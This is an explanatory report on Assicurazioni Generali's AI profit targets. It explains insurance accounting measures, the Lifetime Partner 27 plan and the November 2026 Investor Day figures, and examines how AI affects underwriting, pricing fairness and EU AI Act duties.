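# Generali's raised AI target: underwriting, claims and the 2027 plan

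## What is Generali, and how does an insurer make its profit?

Assicurazioni Generali is an Italian insurance and asset management group. It was founded in Trieste in December 1831, according to its annual report, *Relazione Annuale Integrata e Bilancio Consolidato 2025* (2026), and its registered office is still in the city. The group has 75 million customers, more than 88,000 employees and 163,000 agents. It has a leading position in Europe and a growing one in Asia and the Americas.

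In November 2026 Generali told investors in London that it expected AI to add more than €200 million a year to its operating result, on a run-rate basis, by the end of that year. That figure is hard to judge without knowing what "operating result" and "run rate" mean here and how an insurer makes money.

### The group and its businesses

Generali wrote €98.1 billion of premiums (what customers pay for cover) in 2025, according to its annual results (Generali, 2026). Life insurance accounted for €61.9 billion and property and casualty insurance for €36.2 billion.

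The life business sells savings policies, health cover, protection against events such as death, and unit-linked policies, whose value follows that of investment funds. Many of these contracts run for years, and the insurer spreads their profit over that time. It estimates at the start what a policy will earn, records that amount in a balance called the contractual service margin, and releases part of it into profit each year. In 2025, releases of about €3.2 billion made up most of Generali's life operating result.

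Property and casualty covers the rest of insurance, such as cars, homes, businesses and travel. The asset and wealth management segment consists of Banca Generali, which is a bank, and companies that invest money for Generali's own insurers and for outside customers. The whole group had €900 billion under management at the end of 2025.

| Operating result, € million | 2025 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
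| Life | 4,154 | 3,982 |
| Property and casualty | 3,663 | 3,052 |
| Asset and wealth management | 1,194 | 1,176 |
| Holding company and smaller businesses | −610 | −536 |
| Consolidation adjustments | −397 | −379 |
| Whole group | 8,004 | 7,295 |

The holding line is negative mainly because it includes head office costs. The consolidation adjustments remove amounts that one part of the group earned from another, which would otherwise be counted twice.

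In the first nine months of 2026, the latest period available, Generali reported premiums of €76.5 billion and an operating result of €6.4 billion, 8.5% more than a year earlier. Life insurance contributed €3.3 billion to the operating result and property and casualty insurance €2.86 billion, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Generali* (2026), an Italian news agency report.

### What happens to €100 of premium

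A property and casualty insurer collects its money before it knows what the cover will cost. In an invented example, a driver pays €100 on 1 January for a year of motor cover. Most drivers will have no accident that year and a few will have very expensive ones, so the amounts below are averages over many thousands of policies.

| Invented example | € |
| --- | --- |
| Premium | 100 |
| Claims (repairs, injuries, thefts) | −65 |
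| Selling costs, mostly the agent's commission | −20 |
| Administration (staff, offices, computers) | −8 |
| Profit from the insurance itself | 7 |
| Investment income | 3 |
| Total profit before tax | 10 |

The insurer earns investment income because it collects premiums before it pays claims. The premium arrives in January, but the accidents happen throughout the year, and a serious injury claim can take years to settle. Until then the insurer invests the money, mostly in bonds and similar assets.

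Three ratios summarise the insurance part of the table:

- The loss ratio is the cost of claims divided by insurance revenue: 65 / 100 = 65%.
- The expense ratio is the cost of selling and running the insurance divided by insurance revenue: (20 + 8) / 100 = 28%.
- The combined ratio is the sum of the two, 93%. What is left over, 7%, is the profit margin on the insurance itself.

A combined ratio above 100% means that the insurance loses money, but the company can still make a profit if its investments earn more than that loss. At 102%, the insurer in the example would lose €2 on the insurance, earn €3 on its investments and keep €1.

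The denominator in the ratios is insurance revenue, which is close to premium but is counted as the insurer provides the cover. In the example, the policy starts on 1 January, so premium and revenue are the same. If the driver had bought the same policy on 1 October, the insurer would have provided only a quarter of the cover by the end of December, so it would count €25 as revenue for that year and €75 for the next.

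How much an insurer can save with AI depends partly on the size of the cost it reduces. Cutting the cost of claims by 1% adds 65 cents to the profit on this policy, compared with 8 cents for a 1% cut in administration. Underwriting, the choice of which risks to insure, on what terms and at what price, also affects profit through claims, because it determines how much premium the insurer collects for the claims it is likely to pay.

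### The same sums for Generali

Generali's actual proportions are close to the invented ones. In 2025 its property and casualty business had insurance revenue of €35,246 million, a loss ratio of 63.2% and an expense ratio of 29.4%, for a combined ratio of 92.6%. The remaining 7.4% of revenue is about €2,608 million, slightly below the reported insurance result of €2,613 million because the ratios are rounded. Investments added €1,050 million to the reported result, for the total of €3,663 million in the table of segments. One percentage point on the combined ratio was therefore worth about €350 million.

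The loss ratio is itself a sum of several things, and only some of them have to do with how well the company picks its customers or handles their claims. For 2025 it breaks down as follows:

| Part of the loss ratio, 2025 | % of revenue |
| --- | --- |
| Claims from the current year, without natural catastrophes | 64.3 |
| Natural catastrophes | 1.7 |
| Discounting | −1.7 |
| Claims from earlier years | −1.1 |
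| Loss ratio | 63.2 |

Discounting is an accounting step that records a claim due to be paid in three years at less than its full amount, because the insurer can earn interest in the meantime. The line for earlier years is negative because old claims cost less than Generali had assumed when it set money aside for them. Better underwriting or claims handling should show up mainly in the first line, though price rises and repair-cost inflation also affect it.

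Natural catastrophes cost Generali €1,202 million in 2024 and €593 million in 2025, a drop that by itself lowered the ratio by about two points. The expense ratio rose by 0.6 points, though, which Generali attributed entirely to higher selling costs. The group measures running costs separately with the GEX ratio, which is general expenses divided by gross insurance revenue, and uses it for its property and casualty efficiency target.

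Investment income can hide what is happening in the insurance business. In the first nine months of 2026, the combined ratio rose slightly, to 92.8%. Morningstar's *Generali Signals Confidence in Beating Targets After Earnings Rise* (2026) reported higher losses from natural catastrophes and man-made events in the same period. The property and casualty operating result still grew by 4.5%, but nearly all of that growth came from investments. The insurance result was stable at about €2 billion, while the investment result rose from €736 million to €853 million, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor.

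### What the operating result leaves out

The operating result is Generali's main measure of profit, and analysts and investors watch it closely. Generali has defined it as the pre-tax profit of each line of business, with the items regrouped to suit that business and "net non-operating costs" left out. It adds up insurance profit, regular investment income and fees from managing money, and subtracts the head office's running costs.

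In 2025 the operating result was €8,004 million, and profit before tax was €1,641 million lower, at €6,363 million. Insurerbrain's *Generali/2025/FY/Financial supplement* (2026), a copy of the group's figures on a data site, lists the items that make up the difference, which include interest on debt, write-downs of assets that have lost value, and gains and losses on some investments. Those investment items went from a gain of €28 million in 2024 to a loss of €214 million in 2025. It is reasonable to keep them out of the operating result because they depend on markets and are a poor measure of how well the company sells and manages insurance. After deducting tax and the share of profit that belongs to outside shareholders in subsidiaries, Generali had a net result of €4,172 million for 2025.

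The operating result also excludes restructuring charges and the costs of integrating acquired companies. Suppose an insurer automates part of an office, pays the departing staff €20 million and saves €12 million a year in wages. If it books the €20 million as a restructuring charge, the operating result includes the annual saving but not the cost of achieving it. To judge whether the change paid off, a reader also needs to find the charge further down the accounts.

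Some costs of change do reduce the operating result, because they are counted in the head office's operating expenses. Those expenses rose by 9.8% to €760 million in 2025, partly because of strategic projects.

### What "run rate" means

A run-rate benefit is the gain that measures in place by a given date would bring over a full year. It can be much larger than the gain recorded in that year's accounts.

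If the same invented saving of €12 million a year, or €1 million a month, starts on 1 October 2026, the insurer's 2026 accounts will include three months of it, or €3 million. The run-rate benefit at the end of 2026 will be €12 million. If the saving lasts, the 2027 accounts will include the full €12 million, €9 million more than in 2026. If the saving started on 31 December 2026 instead, it would add almost nothing to the 2026 accounts but still add €12 million to the run rate.

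Both figures are legitimate. The €3 million has already been saved, and an accountant could in principle trace it in the books, while the €12 million is partly a forecast because it assumes that the saving will continue at the same pace. Run rates from successive years cannot be added together, because the later figure includes the earlier one. A company that reports a run rate of €12 million at the end of one year and €20 million at the end of the next has found €8 million of new yearly savings.

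The term also doesn't specify whether the figure is gross or net, meaning whether the company has already subtracted the cost of the software and of the people who run it. Only the company can clarify this.

### The 2027 plan

Generali's AI figures are part of its strategy for 2025 to 2027, "Lifetime Partner 27: Driving Excellence", which management presented to investors in Venice on 30 January 2025. For shareholders, the plan mainly sets targets for earnings per share, cash and dividends. In its launch announcement, Generali (2025) set out three priorities for reaching them. The first was customer relationships. The second was what it called core capabilities, which covers growth in the more profitable kinds of insurance as well as pricing, underwriting, claims and asset management. The third was the operating model, where it aimed to centralise more work and share more computer systems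 between countries.

AI and data together formed one of the plan's "foundations", beside people and sustainability, and were meant to support all three priorities rather than be a priority themselves. Generali planned to give agents AI-supported tools for assessment, selling and administration. It also planned to use generative AI, which produces text and other content, to help with claims and urgent customer requests. At the time, Generali had 300 people working only on AI and data, and it budgeted for AI and technology together. In the passage on underwriting and pricing, it promised "data-driven" methods without mentioning AI. However, the announcement did list "technical excellence", which in insurance roughly means pricing well and controlling claims, as something AI should improve.

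Generali's strategy for 2022 to 2024 already included using AI to improve claims management, though this came last in a list of innovations on the group's web page, *Strategy*. On the current version of that page, Generali describes AI and data as a key pillar of the strategy and counts 16 flagship applications that it is extending across its businesses and countries. In April 2025 the group also announced a research centre for data science and AI, the Agorai Innovation Hub, which will be in Palazzo Carciotti in Trieste, where the founders signed the deed in 1831.

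The launch announcement gave figures for much of the plan, including the share of customer interactions that should be digital by 2027, but no figure for how much AI should add to profit.

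## What did Generali announce in November 2026, and how has its AI target moved?

Generali gave figures for AI later in the plan, first in March 2026 and again on 18 November 2026. The November figures came at an Investor Day in London, a meeting where managers present strategy and progress to shareholders and analysts. Most of the news there was about the plan as a whole. In a statement quoted by Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, chief executive Philippe Donnet said the group was fully on course to exceed every target in the plan.

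### The plan's targets and the progress so far

The targets below date from January 2025. The information on progress comes from two news reports published on the morning of the event, Teleborsa's *Generali, Investor Day* (2026) and Morningstar's *Generali Expects to Exceed 2027 Targets as AI Adoption Ramps Up* (2026).

| Measure | Target in the 2027 plan | Stated in November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
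| Adjusted earnings per share | Growth of 8–10% a year, 2024–2027 | Growth of more than 14% a year expected, 2024–2026 |
| Cumulative net holding cash flow | More than €11 billion, 2025–2027 | More than €7.6 billion expected by the end of 2026 |
| Dividend per share | Growth of more than 10% a year | On course for more than 10% a year |
| Share buybacks | At least €1.5 billion | €1 billion completed |

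Earnings per share is the profit that belongs to shareholders divided by the number of shares. Generali bases this target on adjusted profit, which leaves out items such as gains from selling businesses and price swings on some investments. The growth rate is compound, so if earnings per share were 100 in 2024, growth of 10% a year, the top of Generali's range, would take them to 133 in 2027. Growth of 14% a year takes them to 130 by the end of 2026, so Generali would need about 2.4% more in 2027 to reach the top of the range.

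Growth is slowing, though. Adjusted earnings per share rose by 16.2% in 2025, so an average of 14% over two years implies roughly 12% in 2026. That is consistent with the first nine months of 2026, when the adjusted net result rose by 12% to €3.7 billion, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported.

Net holding cash flow is the cash that reaches the parent company, mostly as dividends from its insurers in each country, after the parent has paid its own expenses, interest and tax. Generali pays its shareholders from this cash. "Cumulative" means the total over the years of the plan. Generali collected €7.6 billion in the first two years and needs another €3.4 billion in 2027, which is less than the yearly average so far. This measure reacts slowly to changes in the business because the cash the parent collects in one year comes largely from its subsidiaries' profits of the year before, so a saving from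 AI in 2026 would mostly reach the parent in 2027.

The dividend target starts from a baseline of €1.28 per share for 2024, which Generali (2025) gave in a presentation on its capital management. In March 2026 the company proposed a dividend of €1.64, an increase of about 13% a year over two years. The target also includes a "ratchet", a commitment not to lower the dividend from one year to the next.

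In a buyback, a company buys its own shares and usually cancels them, which divides the same profit among fewer shares and raises earnings per share even if the business has not grown. Generali said in August 2026 that it would start a new €500 million buyback, according to Reuters' *Generali beats first-half forecasts, launches €500 million share buyback*. With €1 billion completed by November, another €500 million would bring the total to the plan's minimum.

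The plan also has targets for each line of business, and Generali's forecasts are closer to some of these. Quartr's *Assicurazioni Generali (G) Investor Day 2025 summary* (2026), an automated summary of the launch event, lists targets of 8–9% annual growth in the property and casualty operating result and 4–5% in life. In November Generali expected annual growth of 12% and 5% for 2024 to 2026, according to Teleborsa. It also expected a margin on new life business of around 5.9% at the end of 2026, against a 2027 target of about 6%. This margin compares the profit the insurer expects over the life of new policies with the premiums it expects from them. The claim to be "on course to exceed all targets" is partly a forecast for 2027, because Generali expected the life margin to be slightly below its target at the end of 2026.

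Generali's shares closed 2% lower that day, at €43.54. A move of that size can have many causes, and the company had published its nine-month results five days earlier.

### The AI figures by date

| Date of the statement | Figure | What it measures | For when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2026, about the original plan | Around €300 million | Efficiency gains | Presumably 2027 |
| March 2026 | More than €350 million | Efficiency gains | 2027 |
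| November 2026 | More than €200 million | Run-rate benefit to the operating result | End of 2026 |

The two March figures come from Donnet's opening remarks on a call with analysts, transcribed in Generali's *Full year 2025 results as of 31 December 2025*. Donnet said that in developing the plan the company had "targeted around 300 million Euro of efficiency gains thanks to AI implementation". He said work was running ahead of the original assumptions, so Generali was raising its ambition for 2027 to more than €350 million. That is an increase of at least €50 million, or about a sixth. Donnet did not give a year for the €300 million, but he probably meant 2027, when the plan ends.

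Generali probably did not publish the €300 million target when it launched the plan. Neither the launch announcement nor Quartr's summary, which draws on the event's transcript and slides, gives a euro figure for AI. The summary is automated and could have missed a number, so the Venice presentation may still have mentioned the target. But if Generali first disclosed it in March 2026, investors learned of the original target and its increase in the same speech. They could not have held Generali to €300 million during the plan's first year, and they have only the company's word that €350 million is more than it first intended.

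When an analyst on the same call asked how far away the larger gains in claims management were, general manager Marco Sesana said some of the benefit would come within the current plan and "much more" probably in the next one. He expected the technology to deliver significant gains within about three to five years. Spreading it would take longer, because Generali was building the tools for one country at a time and would then have to adapt them for the others. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported from the Investor Day that the next plan is due between the end of 2027 and the beginning of 2028, so Generali may not set a target for those later gains until then.

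The November figure of €200 million comes from Generali's Investor Day statement. It equals 2.5% of the company's 2025 operating result. Generali presented the figure alongside its spending on technology and AI, which it expects to reach €1.2–1.3 billion by 2027.

### Did Generali raise its AI target again in November?

The magazine Insurance Business reported that Generali had raised its AI target. In *Generali raises AI target as group expects to beat all plan targets*, Rosanes (2026) wrote that deployments in underwriting and claims had pushed the AI benefit "well above original ambition". The headline and the summary beneath it don't specify a new amount, a year or the original ambition.

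No raised figure appears in the other coverage that day either. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor quoted the AI passage of Generali's statement at length, and the only benefit in it is the €200 million for the end of 2026. Morningstar and Teleborsa's *Generali, dall'AI oltre 200 milioni di euro di contributo al risultato operativo* (2026), an article devoted to the AI announcement, also report only that benefit.

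There are three plausible explanations:

- Generali gave a new target for 2027, above €350 million, in its slides or in the presentations in London. This is the plainest reading of the headline.
- The headline refers to the increase from €300 million to €350 million, which was eight months old by then. An increase of a sixth would also be a modest basis for "well above".
- Generali had an internal goal for the end of 2026, and €200 million exceeds it. That would be good progress, but it would not be a raised target.

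The evidence does not show which one is right. The latest 2027 target with a known amount is therefore the March figure of more than €350 million. The €200 million is a forecast for 2026, not the new target.

AI savings were not among the financial targets that Generali announced in January 2025, so the company could beat "all targets", as it says it will, and still miss its ambition for AI.

### Why €200 million after €350 million need not be a cut

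The simplest reason for the difference is that the €200 million figure is for the end of 2026, while the €350 million is what Generali expects in 2027. If the two figures measure the same thing, Generali would have to add about €150 million in one year, after taking at least two years to reach the first €200 million. That is a steep increase, but it is roughly what one would expect if Generali tests its tools in a few countries before extending them to the rest.

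They may well not measure the same thing. In March Donnet spoke of efficiency gains, and in November the company spoke of a contribution to the operating result. An invented example shows how far apart these can be. An insurer buys software that reads repair invoices, and this frees staff time worth €10 million a year:

| Invented example | € million a year |
| --- | --- |
| Staff time freed (the efficiency gain) | 10 |
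| Cost of running the software | −2 |
| Freed time that staff spend on answering customers faster | −3 |
| Increase in the operating result | 5 |

The insurer could truthfully report an efficiency gain of €10 million or a profit increase of €5 million. The time in the third line, which staff spend on better service, may be worth a lot to customers, but it doesn't reduce the wage bill, so it raises profit only if the better service brings in more business.

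The operating result can also rise by more than the original efficiency gain. If the software also finds €6 million of overcharging by garages, for example, the operating result rises by €11 million. Whether Generali would count lower claims payments as "efficiency" is unclear. The same question applies to better pricing, which can increase profit without saving work.

The two figures may also differ in timing. Generali stated the €200 million as a run rate, but Donnet gave the €350 million only as an ambition for 2027. That could mean the amount Generali gains during 2027 or the run rate it reaches by the end of the year. The first would be harder to meet, because tools introduced late in 2027 would add little to that year's total.

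Generali could clear most of this up by publishing one table with both figures on the same basis, before and after running costs. Without it, the drop from 350 to 200 is not enough to tell whether the programme has fallen behind or is on schedule.

### What "cumulative run-rate benefit" can mean

In English, Morningstar described the €200 million as a "cumulative run-rate benefit". The phrase is awkward because "cumulative" suggests a total over several years, while a run rate is an annual amount.

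Generali may have added up the annual savings from its AI projects. If the tools it introduced in 2025 save €80 million a year and those it introduced in 2026 save another €120 million, the cumulative run rate at the end of 2026 is €200 million a year.

The other possibility is that Generali added up savings from different years. Savings of €70 million in 2025 and €130 million in 2026 would also total €200 million, but the yearly benefit would be only €130 million.

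The first reading is much more likely. Generali's Italian wording is "contributo positivo complessivo a regime". "Complessivo" means overall, and "a regime" describes something fully up and running, so the phrase fits the combined yearly effect of all the projects. The second reading would also make the term "run-rate" redundant.

Another published figure of more than €200 million does combine several years. According to a web page by AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business and a supplier to Generali, the group saved more than €200 million in operating costs in the first three years of using its main AI applications, or about €67 million a year on average. The figure seems to include ordinary automation too, as the page refers to "AI and animation", presumably a slip for "automation". The page is undated, but it gives Generali 71 million customers, compared with 75 million in the annual report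 for 2025, so it is probably older than that report.

The two figures are distinct, but judging by the older one, some of Generali's AI savings seem to have begun before the 2027 plan or early in it. The coverage of the November statement gives no start date for the €200 million, so it could include only gains since January 2025 or all gains since the first projects. If it includes all of them, part of the benefit was already in the 2024 profit and cannot explain any of the growth since then.

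### The 16 use cases

In November Generali said it was speeding up the adoption of AI through 16 priority use cases (each a defined application of AI to one task) in pricing, underwriting, claims handling and operations. Its web page *AI & Data-Driven Excellence* gives the same number and areas, but doesn't name the use cases or give the number in each area.

Generali and its supplier have described some individual applications:

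| Area | Applications described | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims handling | Automatic settlement of some claims; a model that proposes a payout in injury negotiations | AWS |
| Claims handling | Agentic AI for damage to property, on trial in Eastern Europe, Spain and Portugal | Generali |
| Pricing and underwriting | Faster quotations; more advanced risk models, still in development | AWS |
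| Operations | An assistant that answers customers' requests for help at any hour | AWS |
| Operations | Generali Core Tech, a unit that uses AI to write the group's insurance software | Generali |

The grouping into areas is partly a judgement, and some of these may not be among the 16. The 16 can't be all of Generali's AI. AWS counted more than 50 AI applications at the group, up from 5 three years earlier, and reported a goal of 200 in another three years. Generali's web page also lists general-purpose AI tools for employees separately from the 16. The €200 million is described only as a benefit from "AI", so it may include some of this other work.

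The AWS page already mentions 16 priority applications. If that page is as old as it seems, Generali has had that many for some time, and the growth in the benefit probably comes more from introducing them in other countries than from developing new ones. This would fit the plan's aim of sharing more systems between countries. AWS counted more than 40 operating companies, many with similar work in claims and underwriting.

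Coverage of the Investor Day does not break down the €200 million by use case or area, so there is no way to tell how much comes from underwriting, claims or cheaper software. Rosanes credited underwriting and claims with the increase. In March, Sesana had named claims management and software development as the areas with the most potential for productivity gains, and did not mention underwriting in that answer. The two accounts are compatible, because underwriting can raise profit through better pricing and choice of risks without making anyone more productive.

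## How does AI raise profit in underwriting and pricing?

AI can raise an insurer's underwriting profit by reducing the work on each policy, which lowers the expense ratio, or by improving how the insurer selects and prices risks, which lowers the loss ratio. For this, insurers mainly use statistical pricing models, which estimate a policy's likely cost from past claims, and language models, which read and write text. Insurers have relied on pricing models for decades, while language models are much newer to the industry.

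### One decision, step by step

How much either kind of software can add to profit depends on the type of insurance. For example, a 23-year-old might want motor insurance, while a small bakery might want to insure its building, ovens and liability to customers.

The insurer first collects information, before it uses the pricing model. The driver fills in an online form, and the insurer looks up the car and past claims in databases, so it has hardly any documents to read. The bakery's broker emails a proposal, a list of past claims and perhaps a surveyor's report. A language model can sort the attachments, flag a missing surveyor's report and draft a request for it. An underwriter decides whether to quote without it.

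Next, the information has to get into fixed fields, because a pricing model works with numbers and categories. The driver's form already collects it that way. For the bakery, an employee traditionally types in the floor area, the wall material and the age of the wiring. A language model can extract these details and compare them with the insurer's requirements. Google Cloud gives an example from Cytora, which makes software for commercial insurers. An insurer requires applicants for cyber cover to have "endpoint protection", meaning security software on their computers. The model finds a statement on page 2 of the form that the applicant uses anti-virus software on all devices, identifies anti-virus as a type of endpoint protection, and concludes that the application qualifies. The model writes out its reasoning so that an underwriter can check it. Here the underwriter might well object,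 since anti-virus is basic protection and the insurer may have wanted more.

The third step is to estimate the expected loss, which is the chance of a claim multiplied by its average cost. For the driver, an invented pricing model might start with a 5% yearly chance of a claim, then multiply it by 1.6 for drivers under 25 and by 0.9 for a rural address, giving 7.2%. If the average claim costs €3,500, the expected loss is €252. Newer machine-learning models can also account for combinations that simple multiplication misses, such as a powerful car being a worse sign for a young driver than for an old one. A language model adds little here, except perhaps by turning old claims notes into data for the pricing model. Actuaries build these models and decide which factors to use, but nobody assesses this driver individually.

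The estimate for the bakery is rougher because the insurer has fewer similar policies to learn from, so the underwriter adjusts it after reading the bakery's documents. The consultancy Capco's white paper *Commercial insurance transformation* describes document packs for mid-sized businesses that contain several years of claims and detailed engineering reports. A language model can summarise these packs, but the summary may leave out an important detail, such as a faulty extractor fan.

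The insurer bases the price on the expected loss. If it wants claims to take up 65% of the premium, as in the earlier €100 example, it charges the driver €252 / 0.65, or about €388. Managers set the rules for discounts in advance. For the bakery, the underwriter may negotiate with the broker within set limits, and a language model can draft the quotation.

Finally, the insurer accepts the risk, refuses it or refers it to someone senior. Fixed rules decide most motor applications, and a person reviews only the unusual ones. Capco describes a similar system for business cover, in which software fast-tracks simple risks and flags unusual ones for senior review or early refusal. An underwriter who sees only the ranked queue may never learn about a good customer the software turned away.

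### Less work per policy

A standard motor policy already takes almost no underwriting labour, so there is little left to save. A policy for the bakery takes more, partly because underwriters also spend time on quotations that customers turn down. Suppose a quotation takes an hour, an hour costs €50, and one quotation in four leads to a sale. Each policy sold then costs €200 in underwriting labour, or 10% of a €2,000 premium. Halving the time would save €100 and lower the policy's expense ratio by five percentage points.

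The insurer keeps that saving only if it employs fewer underwriters or sells more policies with the same number of them. Selling more is plausible in business insurance, where brokers ask several insurers for a price and a quick answer may win the sale.

Generali's chief financial officer, Cristiano Borean, told analysts in March 2026 that administration accounted for 7.2 points of the 2025 expense ratio for the whole property and casualty business. That is about €2.5 billion, and underwriting is only part of it. Cutting all administration costs by 10% would save about €250 million a year and lower the combined ratio by less than one percentage point.

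### Better choice of risks

The gain from better pricing comes largely from what happens to competitors. In another invented example, a market has 1,000 drivers. Half are low-risk, with expected claims of €260 a year each, and half are high-risk, at €520. Insurer A can't tell them apart, so it charges everyone €600. The average claim is €390, which makes its loss ratio 65%. Other costs take 28% of premium, leaving A a profit of 7% of premium, or €42,000.

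Insurer B then enters the market with a model that separates the groups. B aims for the same 65% loss ratio in each, so it charges low-risk drivers €400 and high-risk drivers €800. If every driver picks the cheaper offer, the low-risk drivers go to B and the high-risk drivers stay with A.

| Invented example | A before B arrives | A afterwards | B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customers | 500 low-risk, 500 high-risk | 500 high-risk | 500 low-risk |
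| Price per driver | €600 | €600 | €400 |
| Premiums | €600,000 | €300,000 | €200,000 |
| Claims | €390,000 | €260,000 | €130,000 |
| Loss ratio | 65% | 86.7% | 65% |
| Other costs (28%) | €168,000 | €84,000 | €56,000 |
| Insurance profit | €42,000 | −€44,000 | €14,000 |

A loses money because it kept the customers it was undercharging and lost the ones it was overcharging, which economists call adverse selection. Many people don't shop around, but A loses money even if only half of the low-risk drivers leave. It then collects €450,000 and pays €325,000 in claims, for a loss ratio of 72.2% and a combined ratio just above 100%.

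B can also earn more than the table shows. Since A charges €600, B could charge low-risk drivers €450 and still be €150 cheaper. Its loss ratio would be 57.8% and its profit €32,000. A better model can therefore raise profit without saving any work.

The advantage lasts only while competitors lack an equally good model. Once A can also separate the groups, it will charge €400 and €800 too. The two insurers together will collect €600,000 and pay €390,000 in claims, as A did alone at the start. Low-risk drivers will pay less and high-risk drivers more, but the industry's profit will be back at €42,000. An insurer that improves its pricing may be defending its margin rather than widening it, and a company's estimate of the benefit depends heavily on what the company assumes its rivals would have done.

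### How much is left to gain in motor?

Competing insurers have long been refining their motor prices, so A's single price is an extreme case. On the March 2026 call, an analyst asked Marco Sesana, then Generali's general manager, how far AI would personalise insurance for an ordinary Italian customer. Sesana expected most of the change to be in service. He said prices were typically "already very personalized", especially in motor, though the motor pricing algorithm could become more selective.

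Sesana was more doubtful about tailoring a policy's terms, such as what it covers and excludes. Some terms rest on "a principle of mutualization", meaning that customers with different risks share the cost of one another's losses, and Sesana thought keeping those terms broad could be useful.

Sesana's remarks suggest that AI will add less to retail motor pricing than the example might imply. AI may add more in business insurance, where much of the relevant information is in documents that pricing models have never used. Sesana is leaving Generali at the end of 2026, and deputy chief executive Giulio Terzariol is taking over the general manager's responsibilities, according to il Giornale's *Generali, via Sesana più poteri a Terzariol* (2026).

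### What Generali has in use

The measured underwriting results that Generali's suppliers have published come from one part of the group, Generali Global Corporate & Commercial (GC&C). GC&C serves medium-sized and large companies and their brokers in over 180 countries, according to AI Magazine (2026). On a call with analysts, Terzariol put its size at about €3 billion (Generali, *First Quarter 2026 results as of 31 March 2026*, 2026). If that figure refers to premiums, GC&C is about a twelfth of the property and casualty business.

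GC&C has at least two AI-assisted systems in live use. One is AGORA, a worldwide platform that takes an application from the broker's first email through to the management of the finished policy. The IT company Capgemini worked on the platform, and its *Generali GCC transforms its underwriting business to increase efficiency by 80* describes AI tools that extract data from submissions and add information to them. An Outlook add-in lets underwriters open a case and attach documents from their inbox. A separate Capgemini case study (2026) mentions an assistant that answers questions about the platform and handles service requests.

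Capgemini reports "80% faster completion" of the work that underwriters do before the insurer commits to a policy. That could mean that a ten-hour job now takes two hours, or that people work at 1.8 times the old speed and need about five and a half hours. AI also doesn't account for all of the time saved, because GC&C replaced a collection of older applications with cloud software at the same time. Underwriters previously had to retype information, as Matthew Richardson, GC&C's head of IT operations, told AI Magazine, so connecting the systems would have saved a good deal of time even without AI. The same project cut software licence costs by 60%, which is a direct saving, but Capgemini gives no amount in euros.

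The other live system comes from Sixfold, a company that makes AI software for underwriters. GC&C's cyber team was receiving more applications than it could easily handle and wanted to avoid a large rise in costs. Sixfold's software gathers the available information about an applicant's risk into one dashboard, and the underwriter makes the decision. AI Magazine reports that more than 90% of the underwriters adopted it and that turnaround times fell by half, though the article reads like a supplier's case study. Richardson told the magazine that the companies began working together two years earlier, with almost daily contact between Sixfold and the cyber team.

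Halving turnaround time doesn't mean that underwriters do half the work, because it measures how long a broker waits, and much of that may be time in a queue. GC&C says the benefit is that the team can handle more applications, so the profit should come mainly from growth. None of these accounts gives loss ratios from before and after adoption, so there is no public evidence that either system has helped GC&C choose better risks. Cyber losses are also irregular, so it would probably take several years of claims to tell.

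Other projects are at earlier or less certain stages:

- With the Italian company Ticinum, GC&C developed software that uses satellite and other data to estimate a building's age, materials and number of floors. Intelligent Insurer's *Generali co-develops deep property technology with AI specialist Ticinum* describes the aim as a more detailed map of the buildings GC&C insures. Whether underwriters use it today is unclear.
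- Fincons, an IT supplier, is helping to build a data platform for GC&C that "will enable" AI-powered pricing, so the pricing part is a plan.
- The Massachusetts Institute of Technology began research with Generali in January 2025 on risk modelling, claims assessment and "smart underwriting", according to Insurtech Insights' *Generali Partners with MIT to Advance AI Research in Insurance*. In March 2026 Donnet said three applications from this work were close to delivery, without saying whether any of them concerned underwriting.

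Generali has published much less about motor, home and small-business underwriting, although Sesana described retail customers and small and medium-sized businesses as most of the group's business. Its 16 priority use cases include pricing and underwriting. In May 2026 Sesana said the 16 were 55–60% implemented and that Generali planned to exceed 90%, but he didn't break this down by area or country. In Generali's *First Half 2026 results as of 30 June 2026* (2026), Donnet said that people, AI and data were strengthening the business units' underwriting, but gave no figure.

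GC&C alone probably can't explain much of the expected €200 million benefit from AI. If GC&C spends the same share of revenue on administration as the rest of the business, its administration costs are roughly €216 million a year, and underwriters' time is only part of that. Rosanes reported that underwriting is a main source of the benefit. That would require sizeable gains from retail pricing or from better risk selection at GC&C, and Generali has not published evidence of either.

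### Is finer pricing fair?

In the two-group example, high-risk drivers pay €800 instead of €600, which some may be unable to afford. Motor insurance is required by law, so they may give up driving or drive uninsured. A family on a flood plain may go without home insurance. A model that prices each risk more precisely can leave more people unable to afford insurance, even if it makes no mistakes.

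AI pricing can also discriminate. Since December 2012, EU law has barred insurers from charging men and women different premiums. Even when a model's data leaves out a customer's sex, the type of car, job and yearly mileage can partly reveal it, and so affect the price. Postcodes can also stand in for ethnic origin. The more data a model uses, the more such substitutes that data can contain, and the harder they are for an actuary to notice.

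Insurers reply that accurate prices are fair prices. In Allianz's *Integrating ‘technology with heart’*, executive Sirma Boshnakova argues that greater precision in underwriting leads to "far more competitive and fair pricing for customers". This argument has some merit. Under the single price, each low-risk driver paid €200 more than their own risk justified, and some of those drivers may have been poorer than the people they subsidised. When prices follow risk, a bakery also pays less if it installs a sprinkler.

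But accuracy is only a partial answer to the objection. An insurer that has checked its model's accuracy has a good defence against the charge that the model penalises a group whose claims are no higher than anyone else's. Accuracy doesn't settle who should pay when the higher risk is real and the customer can do nothing about it, as with an inherited illness. If a model could predict every accident perfectly, a driver who was going to have a €5,000 accident would have to pay at least €5,000 for cover, and nobody would need insurance. Customers are paying for some pooling of risk, which is close to Sesana's point about policy terms.

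### What European rules require

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, including assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. According to the Act, such systems can seriously affect people's livelihoods and, if badly designed, lead to financial exclusion and discrimination. The duties include managing risks, checking data quality, keeping records and arranging human oversight. An insurer must also assess such a system's effect on people's fundamental rights before using it.

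These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027. Generali sells health cover in both its life and its property and casualty segments, so the duties can affect both.

The category excludes motor and home insurance because the list names only life and health insurance. It also excludes cover for companies, because the entry concerns individuals. Excluding motor insurance is not an obvious choice, since a driver who cannot afford this compulsory cover may lose their means of getting to work. Other laws still apply, including the EU's data protection rules, which restrict fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person.

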